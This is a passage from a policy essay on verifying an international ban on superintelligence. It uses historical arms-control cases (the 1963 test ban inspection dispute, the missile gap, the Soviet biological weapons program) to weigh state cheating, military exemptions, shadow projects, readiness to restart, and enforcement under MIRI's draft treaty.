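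A better reason to stay worried is that a project that has escaped detection for five years is also five years closer to success. Suppose it needs eight years. At the start, the chance that the project exists and will succeed undetected is 1.7%. After five years without detection, the government has much less reason to believe the project exists, but inspectors have only three years left to find it, and the chance that it exists and will succeed undetected is 1.8%. So falling suspicion doesn't justify cutting inspections, although it does weaken the case for the government starting its own project in response.

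### Three inspections or seven

Negotiations over a nuclear test ban show how a demand for near-certainty can help prevent an agreement. In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a treaty to end all nuclear tests. Monitoring stations could detect tests in the atmosphere fairly well, but someone might have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor to tell whether it was an explosion.

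American officials disagreed about how much assurance they needed. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a meeting in March 1959 at which the acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, said that President Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that this was a new idea. Others replied that nobody had ever expected perfection. In June, officials discussed 100 inspections a year, and McCone thought even that was not quite enough.

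Part of the demand for inspections arose because American analysts greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. After a series of underground tests in 1958, they concluded that earthquakes were harder to distinguish from explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought, and that many more inspections would be needed. Soviet negotiators challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that it took several years for anyone to find the error.

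By the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year, based on checking a fifth of all unidentified tremors. The Soviet Union offered about three, then none, then two or three again. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes a misunderstanding that made agreement harder. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote that he was ready to accept an American offer of two to four inspections, but the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten, in a conversation held without an interpreter.

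The United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year in February 1963, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. In April, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reported a new Western offer, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections, and the treaty signed in August banned tests everywhere except underground.

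Neither three nor seven inspections would have made detection close to certain. Suppose five of the 100 unidentified tremors in a year were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, three inspections would have a 14% chance of finding at least one of the five, seven would have a 31% chance, and 20 would have a 68% chance. Intelligence about where to look would have improved these odds. Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that neither three nor seven came from technical experts, and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

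Verification was one of several obstacles. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing weapons anyway. Khrushchev called inspections spying, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification points out that arguments over verification often conceal a disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all. Later events fit this view. Monitoring had become much better by 1996, when the three countries and others signed a comprehensive ban, but Senate Republicans still blocked the treaty.

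Still, the high American demands led to a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Underground testing became routine, and both superpowers used it to keep developing new weapons. If governments took the same approach to superintelligence, they would limit a ban to large declared data centres and leave covert projects unrestricted.

A government today has better grounds for demanding certainty than Kennedy did, because one missed superintelligence project could be decisive, while one missed underground test would have changed little. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable, and that a race for a lasting monopoly on AI might offer no such basis. But refusing an imperfect ban leaves a rival free to pursue superintelligence openly, with all of its chips. During the test ban debate, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's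 secretary of defense, similarly accepted that a treaty carried some risk of cheating but thought the risk to the United States was greater without one.

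## What fear of secret weapons programs led to in the past

The argument for cheating on a ban assumes that fears of a rival's secret program are right often enough to act on, and that a state will be ruined if its rival cheats. Governments have acted on such fears before, and in several cases people later learned what the rival had been doing.

### The German atomic bomb

The United States started the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, largely out of fear that Germany would build them first. The fear was reasonable at the time. German chemists had split the uranium atom in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was working for the Nazi government. According to HistoryNet, Germany was known to have begun uranium research two years before the Americans. When Allied commandos and bombers damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which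 is used in one kind of reactor, the Germans quickly rebuilt it.

This was good evidence that Germany could try to build a bomb, but it didn't show that Germany had decided to. By the end of 1942 the Germans had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial program. The Allies did not know this. Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence, writes that American officials believed the German project was well ahead of their own. Preston (2017) argues that uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove the Allied effort, because the intelligence came in fragments that were hard to put together.

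General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent the Alsos mission into Europe with the advancing armies to find out how far the Germans had got toward an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later remark that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

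The United States began the Manhattan Project for fear of a German bomb, but continued it after discovering that Germany did not have one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for this reason at the end of 1944. Almost everyone else stayed, and in August 1945 the United States used the bomb against Japan. Spies inside the project had passed its designs to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy.

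The American decision to build the bomb was still defensible. In 1942 nobody could rule out a German bomb, the two countries were at war, and the United States was not breaking any promise. But the fear was mistaken, and acting on it cost about $2 billion and probably brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. A mistaken fear of a rival's superintelligence could do much more harm, because the project it prompted could destroy the country that built it.

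### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, a disparity they called the missile gap.

U.S. officials feared that the Soviet Union would gain a nearly decisive advantage. In 1960, two of the three forecasts in the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* predicted that the Soviets would have enough missiles by the beginning of 1961 to threaten the bases of American bombers, then the main U.S. nuclear deterrent.

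The table shows how many missiles or launchers American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have around the middle of 1961.

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | All agencies | possibly 500 |
| February 1960 | All agencies | 140 to 200 |
| 1960 | Air Force | about 200 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | about 50 |
| September 1961 | All agencies except the Air Force | 10 to 25 |
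| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 |

Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that the true number was four. A 1963 estimate published by the U.S. State Department also found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation missile at only one site, with four launchers. The February 1960 estimate was therefore 35 to 50 times too high.

Analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production or deployment. In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, the CIA's chief estimator, admitted that they would have preferred not to give numbers. They did so because the weapon was so important. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which reprints the draft, says the estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was none. That was reasonable while they could see so little of the country, but it also meant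 that finding nothing did little to lower their estimates.

Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev falsely announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. American military interests also played a part. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, the service most likely to gain from a large Soviet threat, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave low ones. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated the number of ICBMs more accurately, so the American error came partly from assumptions.

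Better intelligence ended the scare. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. The following spring a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Bird and Bird write that only full coverage of every possible launch site could have proved that there was no large missile force. The analysts cut their estimate in September 1961 without that proof. They had good coverage of somewhat more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, according to the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

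By then the United States had started or sped up about a dozen programs for strategic attack. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and was probably ahead by that year. It continued the build-up after the gap had disappeared, eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* criticises American analysts of the period for rarely considering that their estimates, and the weapons bought because of them, might change what the Soviet Union did. Many historians think the American lead was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

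The fear was more wrong about timing than about Soviet ambitions. The United States estimated that the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 working ICBM launchers by October 1963. Construction at all the sites identified by then had begun before December 1961, so most of this growth was probably not a response to the Kennedy administration's build-up. Ignoring the Soviet program altogether would also have been a mistake, though the United States had several more years to respond than the Air Force thought.

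### The Soviet biological weapons program

Unlike those two cases, the Soviet biological weapons program broke a treaty. It is the clearest example of a great power secretly cheating on a ban for many years.

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American program to develop biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and let American and foreign journalists watch. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union, Britain and others. The convention banned the weapons but had no inspection system. According to *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012), Britain had wanted one, but the two superpowers removed it from the draft.

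The Soviet Union was already planning to break the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed the treaty in 1972. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to create a much larger biological weapons program based on genetic engineering. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as part of the civilian biotechnology industry. At its peak the program employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists modified plague bacteria so that standard tests would miss an infection until it was advanced, and developed anthrax that resisted several antibiotics. Its factories made hundreds of tons of some agents.

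### Whether Soviet officials thought America was cheating

Historians disagree about how far Soviet officials believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. If they did believe it, the Soviet Union is a real example of a state that cheated because it feared its rival was cheating.

According to Wellerstein's account of a talk by the historian Milton Leitenberg, the Soviets were completely convinced that the United States was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, because they would have done so in its place. Every scientist from the secret Soviet laboratories whom Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed had been required to attend KGB briefings on the supposed American program. Openness did little to change this belief. In August 1972 four Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and the health minister who led them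 complained that the visit was superficial.

But Zilinskas doubts that the most senior officials shared this belief. He thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have seen raw reports showing that the United States had given up its program, and may not have passed them on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals win money for their projects. Some scientists who heard the KGB briefings considered them crude propaganda.

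The people who pushed hardest for the new program also had other motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted to rebuild Soviet genetics, which had fallen far behind after decades of state suppression. He told officials that the American military was likely to use genetic engineering for weapons. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, was defending a program that some of his colleagues wanted to close.

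Zilinskas lists six factors behind the Soviet decision to build the weapons. Only one involves the supposed American effort, which scientists cited to persuade the Politburo. The other five are an existing weapons program to build on, a civilian industry that could conceal the program, a habit of copying Western military technology, the military balance with the United States and China, and a good chance of keeping the program secret. A Soviet government that fully trusted the United States might well have built the weapons anyway.

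It is likely that many people inside the program sincerely believed in an American threat, and that some of its promoters found the threat useful. An outsider could not easily have told the two apart. It would be just as hard to judge the motives of an intelligence service that warned its government about a rival's hidden AI project and asked for money to match it.

### The part played by American deception

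The United States helped create Moscow's suspicion. In the late 1960s the Army and the FBI used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false information about American biological weapons, including a claim that the United States was continuing a vigorous program. Officials cancelled the operation in the early 1970s, when someone realised that spreading such stories while negotiating a ban was a bad idea. But they could not take the information back, because Moscow would have had little reason to believe an American announcement that the earlier secrets were false.

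Historians differ about how much this deception mattered. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. He describes false reports that reached Moscow through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general working for the Americans, and notes that Soviet leaders stepped up their work in January 1973, around the time such reports were arriving. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake", but the summary of their book in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says only that it may have reinforced an existing belief. Their most specific claim, as reported in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), is that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they falsely believed the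 United States was doing the same.

The deception is not one of Zilinskas's six factors, and an increase in 1973 cannot explain a decision that leaders had made by 1971. False reports from the late 1960s could have influenced that decision, but the relevant Soviet documents are still secret. There is therefore better evidence that American deception made the program bigger or easier to justify than that it caused the program.

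Under a ban on superintelligence, a state might be tempted to hint at a secret capability to deter a rival from cheating. The Soviet case suggests the rival could respond by building one.

### What the violation cost the United States

The United States gave up its biological weapons and suffered almost no visible harm, even though the Soviet Union cheated for about two decades. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons during the Cold War. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that it never completed a system for delivering them by intercontinental missile, and the aircraft that could have spread them were slow and easy to shoot down.

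The known victims of the program were mainly Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The violation also caused diplomatic trouble for the Soviet Union after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to the West in 1989. The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow the following May, according to the National Security Archive.

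Some of the danger may remain, because Russia's military biological laboratories could still hold the modified strains, and Russia has never let outsiders into them. The harm was also limited partly by luck. Former Soviet scientists thought their leaders might have used the weapons against the survivors of a nuclear war, and no such war happened.

A matching American program would have done little to reduce these dangers, because a stockpile of plague does not protect people from the disease. The convention allowed research on defenses such as vaccines and early detection, which do protect people. The United States could also still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, which was one reason Nixon could give up biological weapons with so little loss.

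The result may not carry over to superintelligence, mainly because a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, remove the victim's deterrent. Cheating on the convention was tolerable because the forbidden weapon could not do that. The Soviet program could produce more and worse diseases for 20 years without making the Soviet Union dominant.

The West did not learn the scale of the Soviet program until about 17 years after it began expanding. Detection that slow would come too late in the Plan A scenario, where the covert project takes only about 14 years to reach superintelligence.

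In other ways a hidden AI project would be easier to catch. The Soviet program could use equipment common in ordinary medical factories, and no inspectors were looking for the program. A covert AI project would need large numbers of chips that only a few companies make. The Soviet case is therefore a strong warning against a ban without verification, but it doesn't show how well a verified ban would work.

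### How accurate intelligence services are

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often intelligence is wrong, because investigators study failures more than successes. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2013) writes in *Assessing estimative accuracy* that American intelligence agencies have never systematically checked the accuracy of their estimates. Outside researchers have tried to check estimates about nuclear weapons, and their results seem at first to conflict.

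In 2014, Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published a study of how accurately the United States had judged other states' nuclear weapons programs. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated their programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy-related reasons. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery sees the missing Iraqi weapons of 2003 as part of this pattern and warns that overestimates can lead to rash decisions.

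In Good Authority, Alex Bollfrass reached almost the opposite conclusion, finding that American and British estimates of nuclear programs during the Cold War were correct well over 90% of the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates, though Iraq in 2003 was a major exception.

Part of the explanation may be that the typical error changed. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* studies 199 American judgements, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether particular countries would seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The following counts are calculated from the percentages in its online appendix.

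| Years | Judgements | Correct | Predicted a weapons effort that did not happen | Missed one that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 21 (49%) | 18 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 135 (87%) | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 199 | 156 (78%) | 26 | 17 |

In the late 1950s, most errors in the estimates were false alarms, many of them about friendly countries such as Japan, Sweden and West Germany. In the 1960s there were fewer errors, and more of them were misses. The improvement lasted, and a similar estimate from 1974 was 89% correct. It began before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Better satellites don't seem to explain it either, because they mostly photographed other countries and could not show what a government intended.

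The studies also measure different things. *Misunderestimation* covers only states thought to have tried to build a bomb, while the 199 judgements include many countries that never tried, and it is easy to predict correctly that a country like Portugal will not build nuclear weapons. The judgements are also not independent, since 40 of them concern just two countries, West Germany and Japan.

None of these figures measures how often intelligence agencies detect a great power's hidden project. The 199 judgements were forecasts of up to ten years, mostly about smaller countries. American intelligence did worse on its main rival, the Soviet Union. At the end of the Second World War, intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, and Groves predicted 20 years, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. According to Jackson's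 summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that American intelligence did so much better against Germany because Groves ran that whole effort, while nobody had similar control over the effort against the Soviet Union.

Bollfrass also found that intelligence was less accurate about large and complex nuclear programs, which is discouraging for a ban, since American and Chinese AI development is both. But it was more accurate where international inspections were stricter. Even inspectors who only checked the accounts of declared sites made secret work harder to hide. The restrictions a government refused to accept also suggested to analysts what it wanted to remain free to do. Negotiating a detailed ban could therefore improve each side's intelligence about the other before any inspections began.

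### How much weight these cases can bear

In all three cases, the fear that helped to justify a program was false or greatly exaggerated. The Germans were not close to a bomb, the Soviet Union had four ICBMs rather than hundreds, and the United States had really given up biological weapons. But three cases are very weak evidence of how often such fears are right. If half of such fears were right, three chosen at random would all be wrong one time in eight.

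These three cases are also not a random sample. People remember the missile gap because the fear was mistaken. A different selection could include the Soviet atomic bomb, which arrived sooner than expected, or the Soviet biological program, since an American official who suspected in 1975 that the Soviet Union was cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention would have been right. Historians also can't count programs that nobody has discovered, so secret weapons programs could be more common than the record shows.

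A few cases can still disprove a general rule. The biological weapons case shows that a great power can secretly break a ban for many years without ruining the state that complies. It also shows that great powers do break bans, even when their rivals are complying, so a government cannot dismiss the fear of cheating as paranoia.

All three programs also continued after the main reason for them was gone. The Manhattan Project continued after Strasbourg, the American missile build-up after the satellite photographs, and the Soviet program until the Soviet Union collapsed. By then each had its own staff, budget and supporters, and the American government had found other uses for the first two. A government that starts a secret superintelligence project as a precaution should not assume that it, or its successors, will stop the project if the rival turns out to be complying.

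## Exemptions, hedge projects and threats compared with cheating

A government that doubts its rival will keep to the ban has alternatives to cheating. It could demand an open exemption for its military, or support a small supervised project to track what a cheater might achieve. It could stay ready to restart its own development, or threaten to disable any project its rival is hiding. To compare these options with cheating, a government needs to know whether each would protect it against a real covert project, how the rival would interpret it, and how much it would add to the danger of losing control of AI.

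| Option | Protection if the rival is cheating | What the rival is likely to conclude | Added risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Some, if the project finishes in time | Nothing until it finds out, then that its suspicions were right | High, even if the rival is complying |
| Open military exemption | Some, and probably more than a hidden project gives | That a race is on | High, and higher with each state that claims one |
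| Capped, supervised project | Little directly, but better warning | That the other side wants information, provided both supervise it | Depends on the cap |
| Readiness to restart | Good if inspectors find the project early | That the other side could break out quickly | None until a restart, then high |
| Threat to disable a project | Good if someone finds the project | That an attack is possible, perhaps by mistake | Little |

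### Why a military exemption empties a ban

Existing AI rules usually exempt the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature the same year, excludes national defence. Its parties also don't have to apply it when protecting their national security interests, though they must still respect international law.

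The exclusion doesn't defeat the purpose of either text. The AI Act mostly regulates products and services, and a rule about fair hiring software still helps job applicants if the army ignores it. But a superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it, and the project each government fears most is its rival's military one. A ban with the AI Act's exclusion would therefore leave out the projects that make governments afraid to sign. It might not stop many companies either, since a laboratory could continue its work under a defence contract.

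The danger of losing control grows with the number of states that use the exemption. Suppose each exempt program has a 10% chance of escaping control, independently of the others. If only the United States and China have programs, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%. That chance rises to 41% if all five permanent members of the UN Security Council have programs, and to 61% if all nine nuclear-armed states do.

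Claiming an exemption is at least honest, and it lets the rival see roughly how big the program is, so the two sides could negotiate a limit on it. But a rival that would cheat over a one-in-a-thousand suspicion of a secret program will not be reassured by knowing for certain that a program exists. Exempting only one of the two main rivals would avoid a matching program, but the other would have no reason to sign. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, and most of the world accepted it, but it was not meant to resolve those five states' fears of one another.

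MIRI has written its drafts to bind governments themselves. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would commit each state not to conduct training runs above the limit and to stop anyone else in its territory from doing so. A 15-member council could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but the listed examples do not include military work. A state that wanted an exception for its army would need ten votes, and the head of the treaty's agency would have to judge the work safe. The treaty would also treat unauthorised development above the limits as aimed at superintelligence, so a state could not defend a hidden program as only a precaution.

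### What defensive research could cover

A narrower request would be for permission to do defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. The convention bans developing weapons but not research, and parties may keep dangerous germs if the types and quantities are justified for protective or other peaceful purposes. It sets no numerical limit, so whether a party complies depends on what the work is for.

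Rivals can see what a laboratory does more easily than they can tell why. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported on three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts, and military intelligence planned to reproduce a Russian strain of modified anthrax. American officials said all three were defensive and legal. Some arms control experts thought the bomblet broke the convention, which has no defensive exception for weapons themselves. The United States had not mentioned the projects in the declarations that parties exchange each year, so another government that discovered them could easily have concluded that the Americans were cheating. Allowing legitimate work can also help a state that really is cheating, as the Soviet Union did when it hid its weapons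 program inside a civilian industry.

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better because it limits a quantity, which inspectors can check without judging anyone's motives. Each party may keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, but must declare the facilities that make them and accept inspections.

Defensive biology also produces things, such as vaccines, that protect people without threatening anybody. The closest equivalents under a ban on superintelligence would be more secure military networks, better ways to find hidden data centres, and research on controlling AI systems. Much of this work could use existing AI systems, and none of it requires a state to build a superintelligence. A government could therefore claim broad permission for defensive work without an exemption from the ban's main rule. The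 argument for exempting a defensive superintelligence as well is that only a superintelligence could stop another one. If that is true, a "defensive" project would build the same thing as an "offensive" one, so the ban could not permit only defensive projects.

### A supervised shadow project

Under a halt, governments would have to guess what a covert project could achieve. A member of MIRI's team discusses one remedy, in which international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they expect a cheater to have. Its progress would help them estimate how far the cheater might have got.

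He has mixed feelings about this. Sometimes it looks to him like the good guys chasing "a ghost off of a cliff", and at other times like the tests in which security experts attack their own systems to find weaknesses. If international oversight made work toward superintelligence safe enough, he writes, there would be little need for a ban. But he also dislikes the idea of knowing nothing about a possible covert project for years or decades while uncertainty about it grows. He leaves the question to negotiators.

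If a shadow project keeps pace with a real covert project, it reaches the dangerous level at the same time. If the authorities stop it earlier, they have to guess about the last stretch, which matters most. Its size would also be hard to choose, because the same team member's guess for the number of unmonitored chips runs from 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. If progress grows with the square root of computing power, a project at the top of that range would move about seven times as fast as one at the bottom. A shadow project sized for the worst case could easily be the most advanced AI project in the world.

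Spies might also steal any better method the shadow project discovered, and a covert project with few chips would benefit from it most. Governments could reduce the danger by having the shadow project train only models as capable as those that already exist, and measure how much computing power this takes each year. That would show how quickly better algorithms were making hidden chips more useful, without producing a more capable system. The methods would still have to stay secret.

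The Nevada germ factory suggests a safer experiment. Its builders wanted to know whether someone could assemble such a plant from ordinary equipment without being noticed, and they made only harmless bacteria in it. Under a ban, the two governments could have a small team hide a few thousand chips, train nothing on them, and see whether inspectors found them. Repeated tests would measure the chance of detection, which is now mostly guesswork, without adding any risk of losing control.

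A shadow project gives warning but doesn't protect anyone directly. A national hedge project, run by one state for its own defence, might do both. Suppose the hedge would halve the threat from a rival's covert project but had a 10% chance of escaping control. It would be worthwhile, by the rule for when building makes a state safer, only if the rival had more than a 20% chance of succeeding. A lower cap makes the project safer but less likely to be ready in time. Rivals that want a hedge would do better to run one together, because neither would then have to wonder about the purpose of the other's project.

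### Kennedy's four safeguards

Governments have hedged against cheating before without breaking a treaty. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 test ban only on condition of four safeguards, which President Kennedy accepted:

- continuing an active program of underground tests, which the treaty still allowed
- maintaining modern nuclear laboratories and keeping their scientists
- staying ready to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly
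- improving the means of detecting violations

Recent experience explains the interest in readiness. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union ended an informal halt in testing that had lasted almost three years, with a long series of explosions it had evidently prepared during the halt. The United States set off an underground test two weeks later, but took nearly eight months to resume tests in the atmosphere. In March 1962 Kennedy said a free society could not keep its best scientists busy preparing for an experiment that might never take place, but eighteen months later he promised to try to do so.

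The safeguards helped win over the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Soviet Union ratified it too, so American readiness to resume testing did not deter it from joining. For years the United States kept aircraft and a Pacific island base ready for tests in the atmosphere, but it never resumed them.

Three of the four safeguards could be adapted to a ban on superintelligence, but the one about underground tests could not, because permission to continue the dangerous work somewhere else would be an exemption. AI would also be much more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons are, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, points out in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A country might destroy itself by restarting a race to superintelligence, but is unlikely to do so by resuming nuclear tests.

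### How much protection readiness gives

A state could stay ready to restart without a secret project by keeping its declared chips in working order under inspection, employing its AI researchers on permitted work, and planning what to do if it caught its rival cheating.

The option to restart its own AI development could protect a state surprisingly well against a covert project with few chips. In the Plan A scenario, such a project needs about 14 years to do what an open race would do in about one. If the state discovered the project in the first 12 years and restarted with all of its chips, it could probably overtake the cheat, even if restarting took several months. With a 20% chance of finding the project each year, inspectors would discover it in time in 93% of cases. With a 5% chance, they would do so in 46%. The median covert project would take about eight years by the square-root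 rule, which leaves less time to find it. If inspectors have to find it in the first six years, the chances fall to 74% and 26%.

Staying ready to restart a project also avoids most of the danger of having one. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the rival is cheating, and a project has a 10% chance of escaping control. A state that starts a secret project takes the whole 10% risk, even though its rival is probably complying. A state that restarts only after finding a real covert project does so in at most 2% of cases, so its overall risk is at most 0.2%. Even if a hurried restart had an 80% chance of disaster, the overall risk would be at most 1.6%. However, the state has no protection if inspectors miss the rival's project, and it must not restart over every false alarm.

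But readiness to restart looks just like readiness to break out, and each side would see how quickly the other could move. An agreement can also end for reasons unrelated to cheating. *Introducing Plan A* cites New START, which Russia suspended in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If a ban collapsed like this, both sides might restart at once.

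### Idle chips as dry tinder

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that a growing stock of chips would make such a collapse much worse. Plan A largely halts software progress from about 2030 but lets computing power keep growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

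New algorithms would accumulate along with chips. Under Plan A, the participating governments decide which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, so a state that left the deal could start using the forbidden ones immediately. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start their own intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks this gives everyone a reason to break out first, for fear that someone else is about to.

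The shortest of these times are hard to believe. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a project has. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, more computing power will not shorten the wait. Even so, an explosion that took two months instead of a year would leave inspectors and diplomats very little time.

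Davidson's worry also applies to a ban if chip production continues. The *Tentative Draft* would allow production wherever inspectors could track the chips. Limiting the total number of chips would make a collapse less dangerous, but it would also stop the hidden share of chips from shrinking as the legal stock grew. Davidson would limit new chips and let software improve slowly, at least at first, because governments could build more data centres later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. A full ban would halt software progress too, so this approach wouldn't work there, but the argument about chips still holds. A state needs enough computing power to overtake a small covert project, and anything beyond that mostly makes a general collapse faster.

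MIRI, by contrast, doesn't want anyone to restart, so its *Tentative Draft* lets a state withdraw after 12 months' notice only if it first gives up or disables its equipment for making advanced chips and every group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and lets a departing state keep its nuclear facilities. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

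A rule like MIRI's would stop a state from using withdrawal to get a head start, if other countries could enforce it. But a state that caught its rival cheating would lose the usual remedy and have to rely on the rest of the treaty to stop the covert project. A government already inclined to cheat would probably want to know how the treaty would do that.

### What happens after a finding

In the early 1960s, people discussing arms control focused mostly on whether inspectors could catch a violation. Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in *After Detection—What?* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961) that detection deters a government only if it expects the other side to respond in a way that outweighs the benefits of cheating. He thought the injured side might not respond strongly enough, because the evidence may be open to dispute, a response costs money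 and increases tension, and leaders who championed the treaty may not want to admit that it has failed. He also didn't expect world opinion to punish a violator reliably.

Britain had behaved in much this way in the 1930s. Germany announced in March 1935 that it was rearming in violation of the Treaty of Versailles. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a larger navy than the treaty did.

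The calculations of how much detection is enough all assume that a state acts on what it finds. If there is a 78% chance of detecting a covert project but only a 40% chance that the injured government responds effectively, the chance of stopping the cheat is about 31%, slightly below the 32% needed to deter the countries in Gan's example. Better inspections cannot raise that chance above 40%, so a government would gain more from deciding in advance how it will respond.

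Under the *Tentative Draft*, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, states should first try milder measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans. A state that attacks has to announce publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the others promise not to retaliate.

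Some of this looks hard to enforce. A government whose data centre had just exploded would decide for itself whether to retaliate, especially if it had nuclear weapons. The rules also require less prior approval for force than for inspections. A majority of the council must approve a challenge inspection, but any state with "credible evidence" may take protective action on its own, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. In a dispute between two frightened rivals, it would make more sense to require an offer of inspection before any attack, unless the danger was immediate.

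MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world might treat a state that pursues superintelligence. Most countries imposed severe sanctions on North Korea, and Iran's opponents have repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear program. The results are mixed, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Both countries are much weaker than the states that tried to stop them. China and the United States could each hurt the other's economy with sanctions, but would also hurt their own. A covert project that relied on chips already hidden could continue regardless.

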